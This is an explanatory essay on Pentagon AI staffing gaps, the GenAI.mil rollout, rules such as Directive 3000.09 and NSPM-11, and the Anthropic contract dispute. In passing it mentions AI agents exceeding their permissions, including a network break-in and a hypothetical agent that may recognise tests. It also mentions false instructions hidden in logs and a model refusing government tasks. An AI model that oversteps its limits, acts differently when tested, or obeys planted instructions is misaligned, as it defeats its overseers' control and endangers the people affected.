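More than two million people in the Pentagon use its AI chatbots, but the department can't say exactly how many AI specialists it employs. Auditors reported this in December 2023, and their request that someone be put in charge of fixing it was still open in October 2026. In the meantime, the department moved its central AI office down a level and lost about a tenth of its civilian staff. A skipped test or a badly written contract may therefore result from a shortage of people, regardless of what the office's staff believe about the risks of AI.

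### From Project Maven to the CDAO

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to start AI projects and move them into permanent programmes. Maven's software picks out objects in images and video and flags anything unusual for analysts. In 2018 it created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) under the Pentagon's chief information officer. The centre had to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year, and its first assignments included predicting equipment repairs and helping with disaster relief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

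Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defence, ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in December 2021. The new office absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2022, and its chief reported directly to her. On 14 August 2025 her successor, Steve Feinberg, put the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

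The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, said that whatever the intent, the armed forces would conclude that AI was no longer a priority. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, had previously reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that this "impeded its influence". Congress later required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary.

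In his memo, Feinberg gave the opposite reason for the move, that a single official in charge of research, engineering and deployment could deliver AI sooner. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had made AI "more prominent". One of his examples was that the CDAO no longer has to maintain its own business office, so its staff can concentrate on delivery. Mapes was unlikely to criticise his boss's reorganisation in public, but later events give his view some support. The CDAO launched GenAI.mil four months after the move, and under the January 2026 strategy it still reports to the deputy secretary every month.

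Both sides may be right, because the reorganisation may have helped the staff who deliver software while leaving those who question it short-staffed. CDAO officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that they were unlikely to fill vacancies during the restructuring that followed the move, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The vacancies included posts in the division that promotes responsible AI. The reorganisation can't fully explain the shortage, because the department had frozen civilian hiring more than five months before the move.

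### Why the Pentagon can't count its AI staff

In December 2023, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. Job titles are a poor guide to who does AI work. When the JAIC surveyed 93 civilian employees who said they did AI work, about a quarter were operations researchers. Fewer than ten were computer scientists, and a similar number were meteorologists. The sample was too small to represent the department, but a search for "computer scientist" would have missed most of these employees.

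The lack of a definition also delayed planning. Of 16 defence organisations the JAIC interviewed in 2021, 11 gave it as a reason for not having started a strategy for their AI staff. Some had made their own lists. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency lets managers search personnel records for AI skills, and the Air Force has six labels for enlisted personnel with AI experience or training. These help managers find staff with AI skills, but nobody can combine them into a departmental total because each organisation counts different things.

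Officials have to define AI work before they can count the people doing it. By August 2023 they had approved five roles: building AI, testing it, assessing its risks and ethics, helping others adopt it, and leading policy on it. Each role has a three-digit code, which personnel offices then have to attach to individual posts in their databases. For example, someone who tests AI at an Army laboratory might appear in the records only as a computer scientist. Once posts like this carry the code for AI testers, 672, a planner can count them and see how many are empty. The department also has to decide what education and training each role requires. Otherwise, planners could use the codes to count the people assigned to test AI without knowing how many of them have the skills to do it.

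Several offices have to do this work, so GAO wanted the CDAO to assign responsibility for each step and set a timeline. The CDAO had the authority to do this but had only briefed the other offices on what they might have to do. Its officials wanted to wait until the federal Office of Personnel Management had finished classifying AI jobs. GAO saw no need to wait, because the personnel office expected to finish in 2023, while the Pentagon thought it might need until January 2025 just to update its workforce guidance.

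GAO made three recommendations, and the Pentagon answered with a plan in August 2024.

| GAO's recommendation | The Pentagon's plan | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility for the remaining steps | Issue guidance and name officials in each part of the department by March 2027 | Open |
| Set a timeline for them | Code the AI work roles by September 2026, for which it said it needed more money | Open |
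| Make the personnel plan consistent with the department's strategic plans | Publish a new personnel plan, with pilot schemes for hiring AI staff | Partially addressed |

The Pentagon had sent no further information by September 2025, according to GAO. GAO's recommendation that the department name an owner and set a timeline was still open in October 2026, after the target date for coding the roles had passed. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO then asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act. Some offices may well have coded their posts by then, but the open recommendation means the department has not satisfied GAO that the work is done.

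The Pentagon's inability to count its AI specialists does not necessarily mean that it has too few. Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues (2021), in *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, urged it to make better use of the AI talent it already had. But the Pentagon concluded that it was not ready to compete with industry for large numbers of the best AI specialists, which is separate evidence of a shortage. One of its incentives, an Air Force offer to repay up to $30,000 of a recruit's student loans in return for three years' service, is unlikely to persuade anyone with an offer from a leading AI company.

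### The cuts of 2025

On 28 February 2025 Hegseth ordered that nobody could fill a vacant civilian post without his approval. The department lost about 78,000 of its just over 793,000 civilian employees that year, or slightly under 10 per cent, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Some resigned and some lost their jobs, while the freeze led to nearly 60,000 fewer hires than in recent years.

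By law, the Pentagon must analyse the likely effects before it reduces its civilian workforce. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that it had not done so consistently, in 2025 or in earlier years, and had no plan to learn from the 2025 cuts. Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026) reported that officials agreed they should draw lessons but gave no sign that they would. GAO can't compel them to, and in March 2026 the White House budget director, Russ Vought, told agencies that GAO's views were "not binding".

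None of these figures is specific to AI staff. If AI specialists left at the same rate as everyone else, the department lost about one in ten of them. Their rate may have been higher, because people with AI skills can often find better-paid work elsewhere, or lower, if Hegseth approved exceptions to the freeze for AI posts. The Pentagon would need to know who its AI staff were before the cuts to work out the rate, and GAO had already found that it didn't. One of the few firm figures is for the Responsible AI Division, which had only three of its ten posts filled in February 2026, but that division is far too small to show what happened to AI staff across the department.

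### From 80,000 users to two million

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In February it said that the platform had passed a million unique users and that it would add OpenAI's ChatGPT (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). The reported total was almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September special versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok became available across the department (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

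Stanley's weekly figure of two million, which Graham (2026) also reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, is the most impressive, because a count of unique users includes people who logged in once and never came back. But the weekly figure doesn't show how much people used the platform or whether they wanted to. Collins (2026) explains in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that the Pentagon mandated the use of GenAI.mil and the Air Force began to phase out its own earlier chatbot in favour of it. Stanley's "before" figure of 80,000 was a rough estimate.

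The CDAO created a GenAI.mil Task Force, led by an Army captain and an Air Force captain, to help units use the platform. Its technical experts have worked inside the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps at Fort Bragg, aiming to cut some tasks from days to minutes. This seems a good use of scarce specialists, since experts who work beside planners can see how they use the output and may notice failures that would not be reported to Washington. But the task force's mission is to speed up adoption, and a count of hours saved would not include the useful work of an expert who spends a week stopping a unit from using a bad agent.

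Some offices also use GenAI.mil because they have lost staff. According to Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, the department used 100,000 AI agents built on the platform to handle the extra work after a resignation programme and the war with Iran. He recalled that one team had too few people to finish a report for Congress, so he told them to use GenAI.mil. About a week later, they said it was their best report in five years. Collins does not mention any independent check of that claim. It may be true, but a team that is too short-staffed to write a report may also lack the people to check its figures, which can be wrong even if the report is well written.

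The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that the Pentagon's strategy documents describe AI as a way to support personnel rather than replace them. In Glassman's example, AI did some of the work of people who had left.

### Learning to use a tool and learning how it fails

It is unclear what training, if any, people must complete before using GenAI.mil. When the Pentagon announced that it was adding ChatGPT to the platform, it promised more training for all personnel but did not describe a compulsory course. In July 2026 Major Christopher Clark, who leads the Marine Corps' work on AI, called training "the key" to wider use. He wanted Marines to feel comfortable with the platform, understand how it works and see how it could help in their daily work, according to MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*. He did not mention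 testing whether Marines could spot its mistakes.

Comfort is a reasonable aim for a sergeant who has never tried a chatbot, but staff can now build AI agents without programming skills, and she would need more than comfort to do that. Suppose she wants an agent that reads maintenance logs and orders spare parts. A course on using the tool would teach her to upload the logs and write clear instructions. A course on how the agent fails might include a test of how many errors she catches in 20 completed orders, five of which are wrong. It might also cover what the agent does when a page is missing, or when somebody has hidden a false instruction in a log. She could be very good at using the tool and still be bad at catching its failures.

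Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that service members need to know a system's limits and recognise when not to delegate a decision to it. He thought the staff shortage could make that knowledge harder to spread. If Horowitz and Kahn's proposed experience curve also applies to chatbots, a short course on using them could even make beginners too trusting.

Early critics of GenAI.mil worried about invented answers, bias and leaks of sensitive information, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. To reduce invented answers, the platform has Gemini base its responses on stored Google search results. Some service members feared that this would bring in unreliable material, a concern that a good course would teach them to investigate.

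Lessons about one model's weaknesses may not apply to the next. A planner may learn that one model is bad at estimating distances, then get a replacement that estimates them well but misreads tables. General habits, such as checking a figure against its original source, stay useful for longer. The department could test those habits by planting a few errors in routine work and recording how many people catch them.

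The case for light training is that most people use GenAI.mil for paperwork, where mistakes are usually easy to correct. Christina Dance, an industry adviser at the software company Workday, told MeriTalk that the department had succeeded because it was not putting agents "at the pointy end of the spear". But Collins lists "risk assessments to guide operational planning" among the administrative tasks for which Gemini is designed, and a mistake in one could endanger soldiers. The CDAO also plans to embed agents in the Maven Smart System, which commanders use to direct operations. People who have learned to approve an agent's paperwork without reading it may do the same there.

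They may also have less time to check. Stanley said the Army teaches that a cell of staff who coordinate strikes can handle about 13 or 14 targets a day, whereas American forces struck more than 1,000 a day in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran (AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*). He was comparing one cell with a whole campaign, so the figures do not measure how much AI speeds up a single team. But at the rate the Army teaches, 1,000 targets a day would need about 75 cells. If far fewer people handled them with AI, each person had less time to question a target.

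### When the supplier explains the risk

GAO found in April 2026 that federal officials have struggled to find technical experts to help them evaluate contractors' AI proposals. It also found that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not ready to share lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies did not require them to collect any. One office might learn from a bad purchase that its contract should have required a particular test, and another might then buy a similar system without requiring it.

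An official without expert help has to rely on the supplier to explain both the product and its dangers. Suppose a company offers the Pentagon an AI agent and reports that it stayed within its permissions in 99.9 per cent of test runs. The official may think this sounds very safe and write the figure into the contract as the required standard. A specialist would ask how closely the tests resembled real work, whether the agent could tell that it was being tested, and what it did in the other 0.1 per cent of runs. She might also point out that 100,000 agents with that record, each doing one task a day, would exceed their permissions about 100 times a day.

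This can go wrong even if the supplier is honest. Its engineers trained the model and probably know more about its faults than anyone in government, so officials have good reason to listen to them. But the company also wants the sale, and it chooses which tests to run and how to describe the results. Buying from several companies lets officials compare their claims, though this helps less if the companies all use similar tests or if switching is difficult. BGR reports that one defence official described GenAI.mil as "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into".

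The same shortage makes it hard to judge a supplier's *warnings*. When Anthropic says that its models should not select targets on their own, an official might suspect the company of protecting its reputation or trying to make policy for the armed forces. She needs someone who can assess the technical argument separately from the company's motives. Otherwise she has to rely on how much she trusts the company, which would be a poor guide given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

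Officials who run AI projects seem to recognise the gap. They told GAO that better access to people who know the department's guidelines would help them use AI responsibly, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Such people could help them write better requirements, but examining a supplier's model takes a different skill, so an office that hired only policy specialists might be unable to tell whether a model met those requirements.

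### Britain's search for AI expertise

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a similar problem. Its 2022 AI strategy promised a skills framework to identify what expertise the ministry needed, much as the Pentagon is trying to do with its work roles. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee published *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence*. The committee found a gap between what the ministry said about AI and what it was doing, and thought the ministry still treated AI as something of a novelty. It wanted the ministry to build stronger digital skills and work more closely with companies outside the traditional defence industry.

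Working more closely with industry would give the ministry knowledge it lacks, but could also make it more dependent on suppliers. An engineer who spends two years in the ministry and expects to return to an AI company may be the best person available to judge that company's product, but she has a conflict of interest. The ministry could have her assess a competitor's product, or pair her with a permanent official who would learn from her and stay after she left. Besides the companies, defence officials can turn to Britain's AI Security Institute, a civilian government body that tests advanced models. Its researchers still need help from people who know how the armed forces would use a model.

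The committee relied largely on evidence from witnesses, whereas GAO audited the Pentagon's plans and personnel systems, so the two reports can't show which country has the worse shortage. The British government is expected to reply to a select committee within two months, but it can accept a recommendation long before anyone carries it out, and MPs usually have to ask again to find out what happened. GAO, by contrast, keeps a public record of each recommendation until it is satisfied, so outsiders can see that the Pentagon had not finished identifying its AI workforce nearly three years after the audit.

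## What rules govern military AI, and who can stop a system?

The Pentagon's most detailed rule on military AI covers weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval. It does not apply to language models that help plan a campaign, or to AI agents that attack computer networks, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of the other rules are memos, contract terms and international declarations, which leaders can change without a vote in Congress. A dispute over who may limit military AI reached the American courts in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

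### How much force each kind of rule has

| Kind of rule | Example | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The law creating the AI Futures Steering Committee | Congress | Congress, through hearings and budgets, and sometimes the courts |
| Presidential memorandum | The June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security | The president | The president and his staff |
| Directive or instruction | Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The defence secretary and senior officials | Superiors in the chain of command |
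| Secretary's memo | The January 2026 AI strategy | The defence secretary | Superiors in the chain of command |
| Contract term | A ban on using a model for surveillance | The two parties together | Either party, in court; the government can also cancel |
| International declaration | The 2023 declaration on responsible military AI | Each state for itself | Nobody, though other states can complain |

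A defence secretary can't repeal a statute, but statutes on military AI rarely give outsiders grounds to sue. If the steering committee never met, Congress could summon officials or withhold money, but a citizen would probably have no case. The chain of command enforces directives, so a programme manager who skipped a required review could lose her job, but people harmed by the weapon would struggle to get a court to order the review. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rules out such lawsuits by stating that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government.

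The Pentagon has also not finished deciding which of its offices is responsible for what in AI work. In March 2022 GAO recommended guidance on the roles of the armed forces and other defence organisations. The CDAO issued its own charter in November 2024, but in August 2026 officials were still working on the directive for the rest of the department, which they expected to finish by April 2027. Until they do, an engineer who thinks an AI agent is unsafe may have trouble finding out who is responsible for stopping it.

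### One weapon's path through Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the rules the Army would have to follow if it wanted a drone that circles over a battlefield for two hours, recognises enemy rocket launchers and attacks them without an operator's approval. The directive replaced a version from 2012.

Officials must decide whether the drone is an autonomous weapon, meaning one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Telling the drone to look for launchers of a certain model doesn't count as selecting targets, because under the directive a type of target isn't a "specific target group". If the operator had instead picked out three particular launchers on a screen and the drone had only flown to them, it would be semi-autonomous and need no senior review.

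Several kinds of autonomous weapon are also exempt from the senior review. The main exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against fast or massed attacks, if they fire at equipment rather than people and an operator supervises them. Other exemptions cover weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and non-lethal weapons that act only on equipment, such as jammers. Patriot and Aegis seem to fit the main exemption in their usual defensive role, so the review would not cover the kind of system that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary approvals for military equipment.

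The drone is not exempt, so it needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials must agree each time, so any one of them can stop it.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
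| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Controls, training and doctrine have shown that they can |
| Limits on an attack | The drone stays within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | Tests have assessed its performance in realistic conditions |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in the data, surroundings and use |
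| Correction | Plans for testing exist | Engineers have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The standard for human judgement is loose. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean approving each shot. A commander who understood how the drone picked its targets, and sent it only where she expected to find launchers and no civilians, might meet the standard. So the directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons. The experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the revised version, with its flowchart and a working group to advise applicants, made the review easier to complete without adding major new limits.

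If the Army later changes the drone's algorithms, targets or surroundings, it needs a new review only when the new version "substantially" differs from the one the officials approved. The directive doesn't set a threshold for this. That was manageable when software changed every few years, but if a supplier updates the drone's model every month, someone has to decide every month whether the drone has changed enough to need a new review.

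In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials involved can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the department to announce one. But a waiver removes only the two senior approvals, so the Army would still have to test the drone and have lawyers examine it, which other parts of the directive require.

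Outsiders can't easily tell how often weapons go through the senior review. In 2019, congressional researchers reported that no weapon was known to have done so (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). Four years later, a Pentagon spokesperson would not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Officials may have held reviews in secret, or they may have kept designing weapons that qualify for an exemption. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress ordered the department to send it yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so some legislators should now know which explanation is right.

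### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, which requires Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The new version must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

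The deadline passed on 3 September. In early December there was still no public sign of a new version of the directive, though Hegseth could have issued one without publishing it. A 2023 law requires the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress should learn of even an unpublished change. Unless Hegseth has signed a new version, the 2023 text still applies.

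Trump's memorandum also does more for control of AI than the Pentagon's January strategy does. It requires national security agencies to assure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines these terms. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. This definition is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment, and much clearer than Hegseth's phrase "imperfect alignment". Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum doesn't specify how steerable or controllable a system must be, but it gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Those methods could matter more than the definitions if they include tests of steerability.

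Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had listed uses of AI that agencies must never adopt, including removing humans from decisions critical to using nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 has no such list, but it ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex within 90 days, and either might contain one. The ban had lasted about 19 months, which shows how easily a president can undo a limit set by a predecessor.

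Rocco welcomed the memorandum's orders to update military policies and hire technical experts (*White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). The privacy group EPIC thought the memorandum paid only lip service to civil liberties (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). Both views have some basis, because the memorandum requires respect for the Constitution at several points but leaves commanders and agency heads to police themselves. Nguyen and Horowitz explain that accountability stays in the military chain of command and does not go to an outside regulator (*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*).

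### Software that is not a weapon

Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so a general-purpose model can fall outside it. For example, headquarters staff might ask a language model to read hundreds of surveillance reports and rank 200 possible targets. An officer then approves 50 of them, and crews launch guided missiles. The missiles would be semi-autonomous because a person selected their targets, and the directive would not cover the language model because it is office software. Neither would need an under secretary's review, even if the officer had ten seconds for each target and approved whatever the model ranked highest.

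CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. The proposal needs a limit, because weather forecasts and maps also influence targeting, and three already busy Pentagon officials can't review them all. A workable test might be whether the software names particular people or objects to attack. That would cover the language model in the headquarters but not the weather forecast. It would also exclude a model that helped choose the aims of the campaign, although a mistake there could do more damage. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

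The directive also excludes cyber capabilities. In January 2023 Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, said that other policies governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to include them in the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This was reasonable when people directed most cyber operations. It is harder to defend after the summer of 2026, because the best-documented cases of AI agents exceeding their limits happened on computer networks. The other cyber policies may cover such agents, but outsiders can't check because some of those policies are secret.

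The armed forces are planning to give software a larger part in targeting. In April 2026 the military revised its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told reporters that the military's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That may be true of current practice even if the doctrine describes a different future, but neither the statement nor the doctrine is a rule requiring that a human stay in the loop.

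### Principles, tenets and the weight of a memo

A planning model does come under the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which a defence secretary adopted in a memo of February 2020. Under these, AI should be:

- *responsible*: people exercise appropriate judgement and remain answerable for the AI
- *equitable*: the department takes steps to reduce unintended bias
- *traceable*: staff understand how the AI works and can audit it
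- *reliable*: the AI has well-defined uses, and the department tests it within them
- *governable*: people can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves.

The fourth principle fits general-purpose models badly, because people use them for so many things. Officials can approve a few uses and forbid the rest, which would defeat much of the purpose of GenAI.mil, or they can accept that people will use the model in ways nobody tested.

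The six Responsible AI tenets come from a memo Kathleen Hicks signed in May 2021. They are mostly about how the department should organise itself to follow the principles.

| Tenet | What it asks of the department |
|---|---|
| Governance | Set up oversight and make someone accountable |
| Warfighter trust | Train users, and test and monitor systems so that trust is justified |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Manage risk from design to retirement |
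| Requirements validation | Write responsible AI into what the armed forces ask suppliers to build |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Work with allies, companies and universities |
| AI workforce | Recruit, train and keep people who can do all this |

None of the tenets is specific enough to guide a tester's daily work. They matter because they are supposed to lead to offices and procedures, which have been slow to appear.

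A memo from the deputy secretary is an order, so in principle her subordinates must obey it as they would a Pentagon instruction. The differences between the two are mostly practical. Before an instruction takes effect, the offices it covers negotiate the text, which settles some of their objections in advance. The instruction has a number, names the officials responsible, sets out procedures and stays in force until somebody cancels it, and new staff can look it up. A memo can fall out of use after its author leaves, without anyone deciding to drop it.

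The department's September 2026 instruction on software, for example, requires programmers who use AI to treat its code as unverified and to record which models and versions they used. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. Suppliers must guarantee by contract that they won't train outside models on government data, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An auditor could check each of these requirements, but would find it much harder to check whether the same programmers had been "governable".

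The ethical principles became more binding in the same way. Directive 3000.09 reprints them, and the three officials who review an autonomous weapon must verify that it complies with them. The officials must therefore check the Army's drone against the principles, but no procedure requires a similar check of the language model that ranks targets.

Still, a well-designed memo can be stronger than a vague instruction. Hegseth signed one in September 2026 to speed up the approval of weapons against drones. Each obstacle must have an owner and a deadline, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An applicant who hears nothing for 30 days must alert the secretary's office. If Hicks had attached deadlines like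 these to her tenets, the department might have finished the work. Hegseth has shown that he knows how to make a memo binding, but he has used that to make approval faster, and the memo doesn't require officials who approve a bad system to explain their decision in writing.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

A supplier can restrain an armed force that no regulator oversees by using its contract to prohibit particular uses of its product. Anthropic tried to do this with the Pentagon. The two signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That September the department insisted that the company's model, Claude, be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except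 those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Talks failed in early 2026, just before the war with Iran. Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth also designated it a supply chain risk, a label the government had traditionally reserved for foreign adversaries. He made the designation under two laws, which is why the company ended up in two courts.

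| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Hegseth sends Anthropic notice of both designations |
| 27 August | Judge Rita Lin in California strikes down one designation, and blocks Trump's ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors |
| 25 September | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the appeals court to hear the case again |
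| 18 November | The government asks the court to refuse |

The Pentagon argued that commanders have to know a tool will work when they need it. The appeals court accepted that Claude had already refused some tasks requested by government users, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation overseas. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the department could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce its limits through training. Emil Michael made the political argument that no private company would insert its opinions into the chain of command.

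Anthropic said it made its two exceptions because AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and because domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Better models could resolve the concern about reliability, but they would strengthen the objection to surveillance because they would be better at it. Dario Amodei accepted that the armed forces, not companies, make operational decisions. He said his exceptions concerned broad areas of use and would not affect particular operations.

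That distinction is less clear in a war. If a commander asks Claude to help a swarm of drones choose targets and it refuses under the broad exception, the refusal settles an operational question. The Pentagon is right that a surprise refusal is dangerous, but it need not be a surprise, because Anthropic had announced its limits. The department could have avoided the problem by using Claude only for other work or by buying a different model.

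The two courts disagreed mainly about the government's motives and the meaning of the law. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its own model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority in Washington thought motive was irrelevant under the other law, which "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds limits into its product. Neither court had to decide whether AI is reliable enough to fire a weapon by itself.

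The Pentagon and its contractors still can't use Claude in defence work, while Lin's ruling against the wider bans stands. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports the government's argument that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are weak support for a forecast, but the question is important enough that a rehearing would not be surprising.

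### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work at the end of February 2026, as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and published some of the terms. It accepted use for all lawful purposes. The agreement also bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. xAI had also accepted lawful use as the standard, according to press reports in February.

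The two companies' limits on weapons sound similar, but Anthropic's would have applied even where the law allowed the use, while OpenAI's depends on what the law and Pentagon policy require. Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" human judgement. If the three senior officials approved an autonomous drone that ran on an OpenAI model, it is hard to see how the published clause would prevent it. OpenAI said that its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. That would protect against a later, looser version of the directive, but it would not make the 2023 version stricter.

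OpenAI said it had also kept a technical safeguard. The Pentagon would use its models through the cloud, where the company could run its own safety checks, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved. This may matter more than the wording, because a company that can see how people use its model can notice a breach. Trump's June memorandum sought to limit this kind of influence over deployed systems.

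Under NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report them to the White House. The memorandum and the appeals court's ruling together leave suppliers in a weak position. Henderson described their choice as agreeing to the secretary's demands or risking designation as a national security threat. A large company that the Pentagon can't easily replace might still win concessions in private, but it would be taking a considerable risk.

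### What Congress has proposed

Several members of Congress wanted to turn the disputed limits into law, which would spare suppliers from negotiating them. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, covers nuclear launch, lethal force without human authorisation and domestic surveillance. The nuclear part is the least controversial. In December 2024 Congress declared it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision, and a Senate committee approved a firmer rule in July 2026. Almost all of IST's respondents supported such a rule, while far fewer proposed the other two limits. Congress may well divide over the bill along the same lines.

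The defence authorisation act is the most likely way for any of this to become law, because Congress passes one every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version for fiscal 2027 also contains a plan for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget and authority to run operational tests. Only the Senate had this provision in October, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A command with its own test authority could find faults early, since its testers would work beside the people who use the weapons. But it would also have a conflict of interest, because it exists to promote the weapons it would be testing.

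Without waiting for the act, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes together by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets the next steps, including talks with Congress by the end of the year. According to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation doesn't come.

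How much the president can do alone is unclear. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. According to the National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, and only the special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation. Either way, the Senate would have to confirm the four-star commander, which would give senators a chance to ask about human control before the command is running.

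### Britain, NATO and the international declarations

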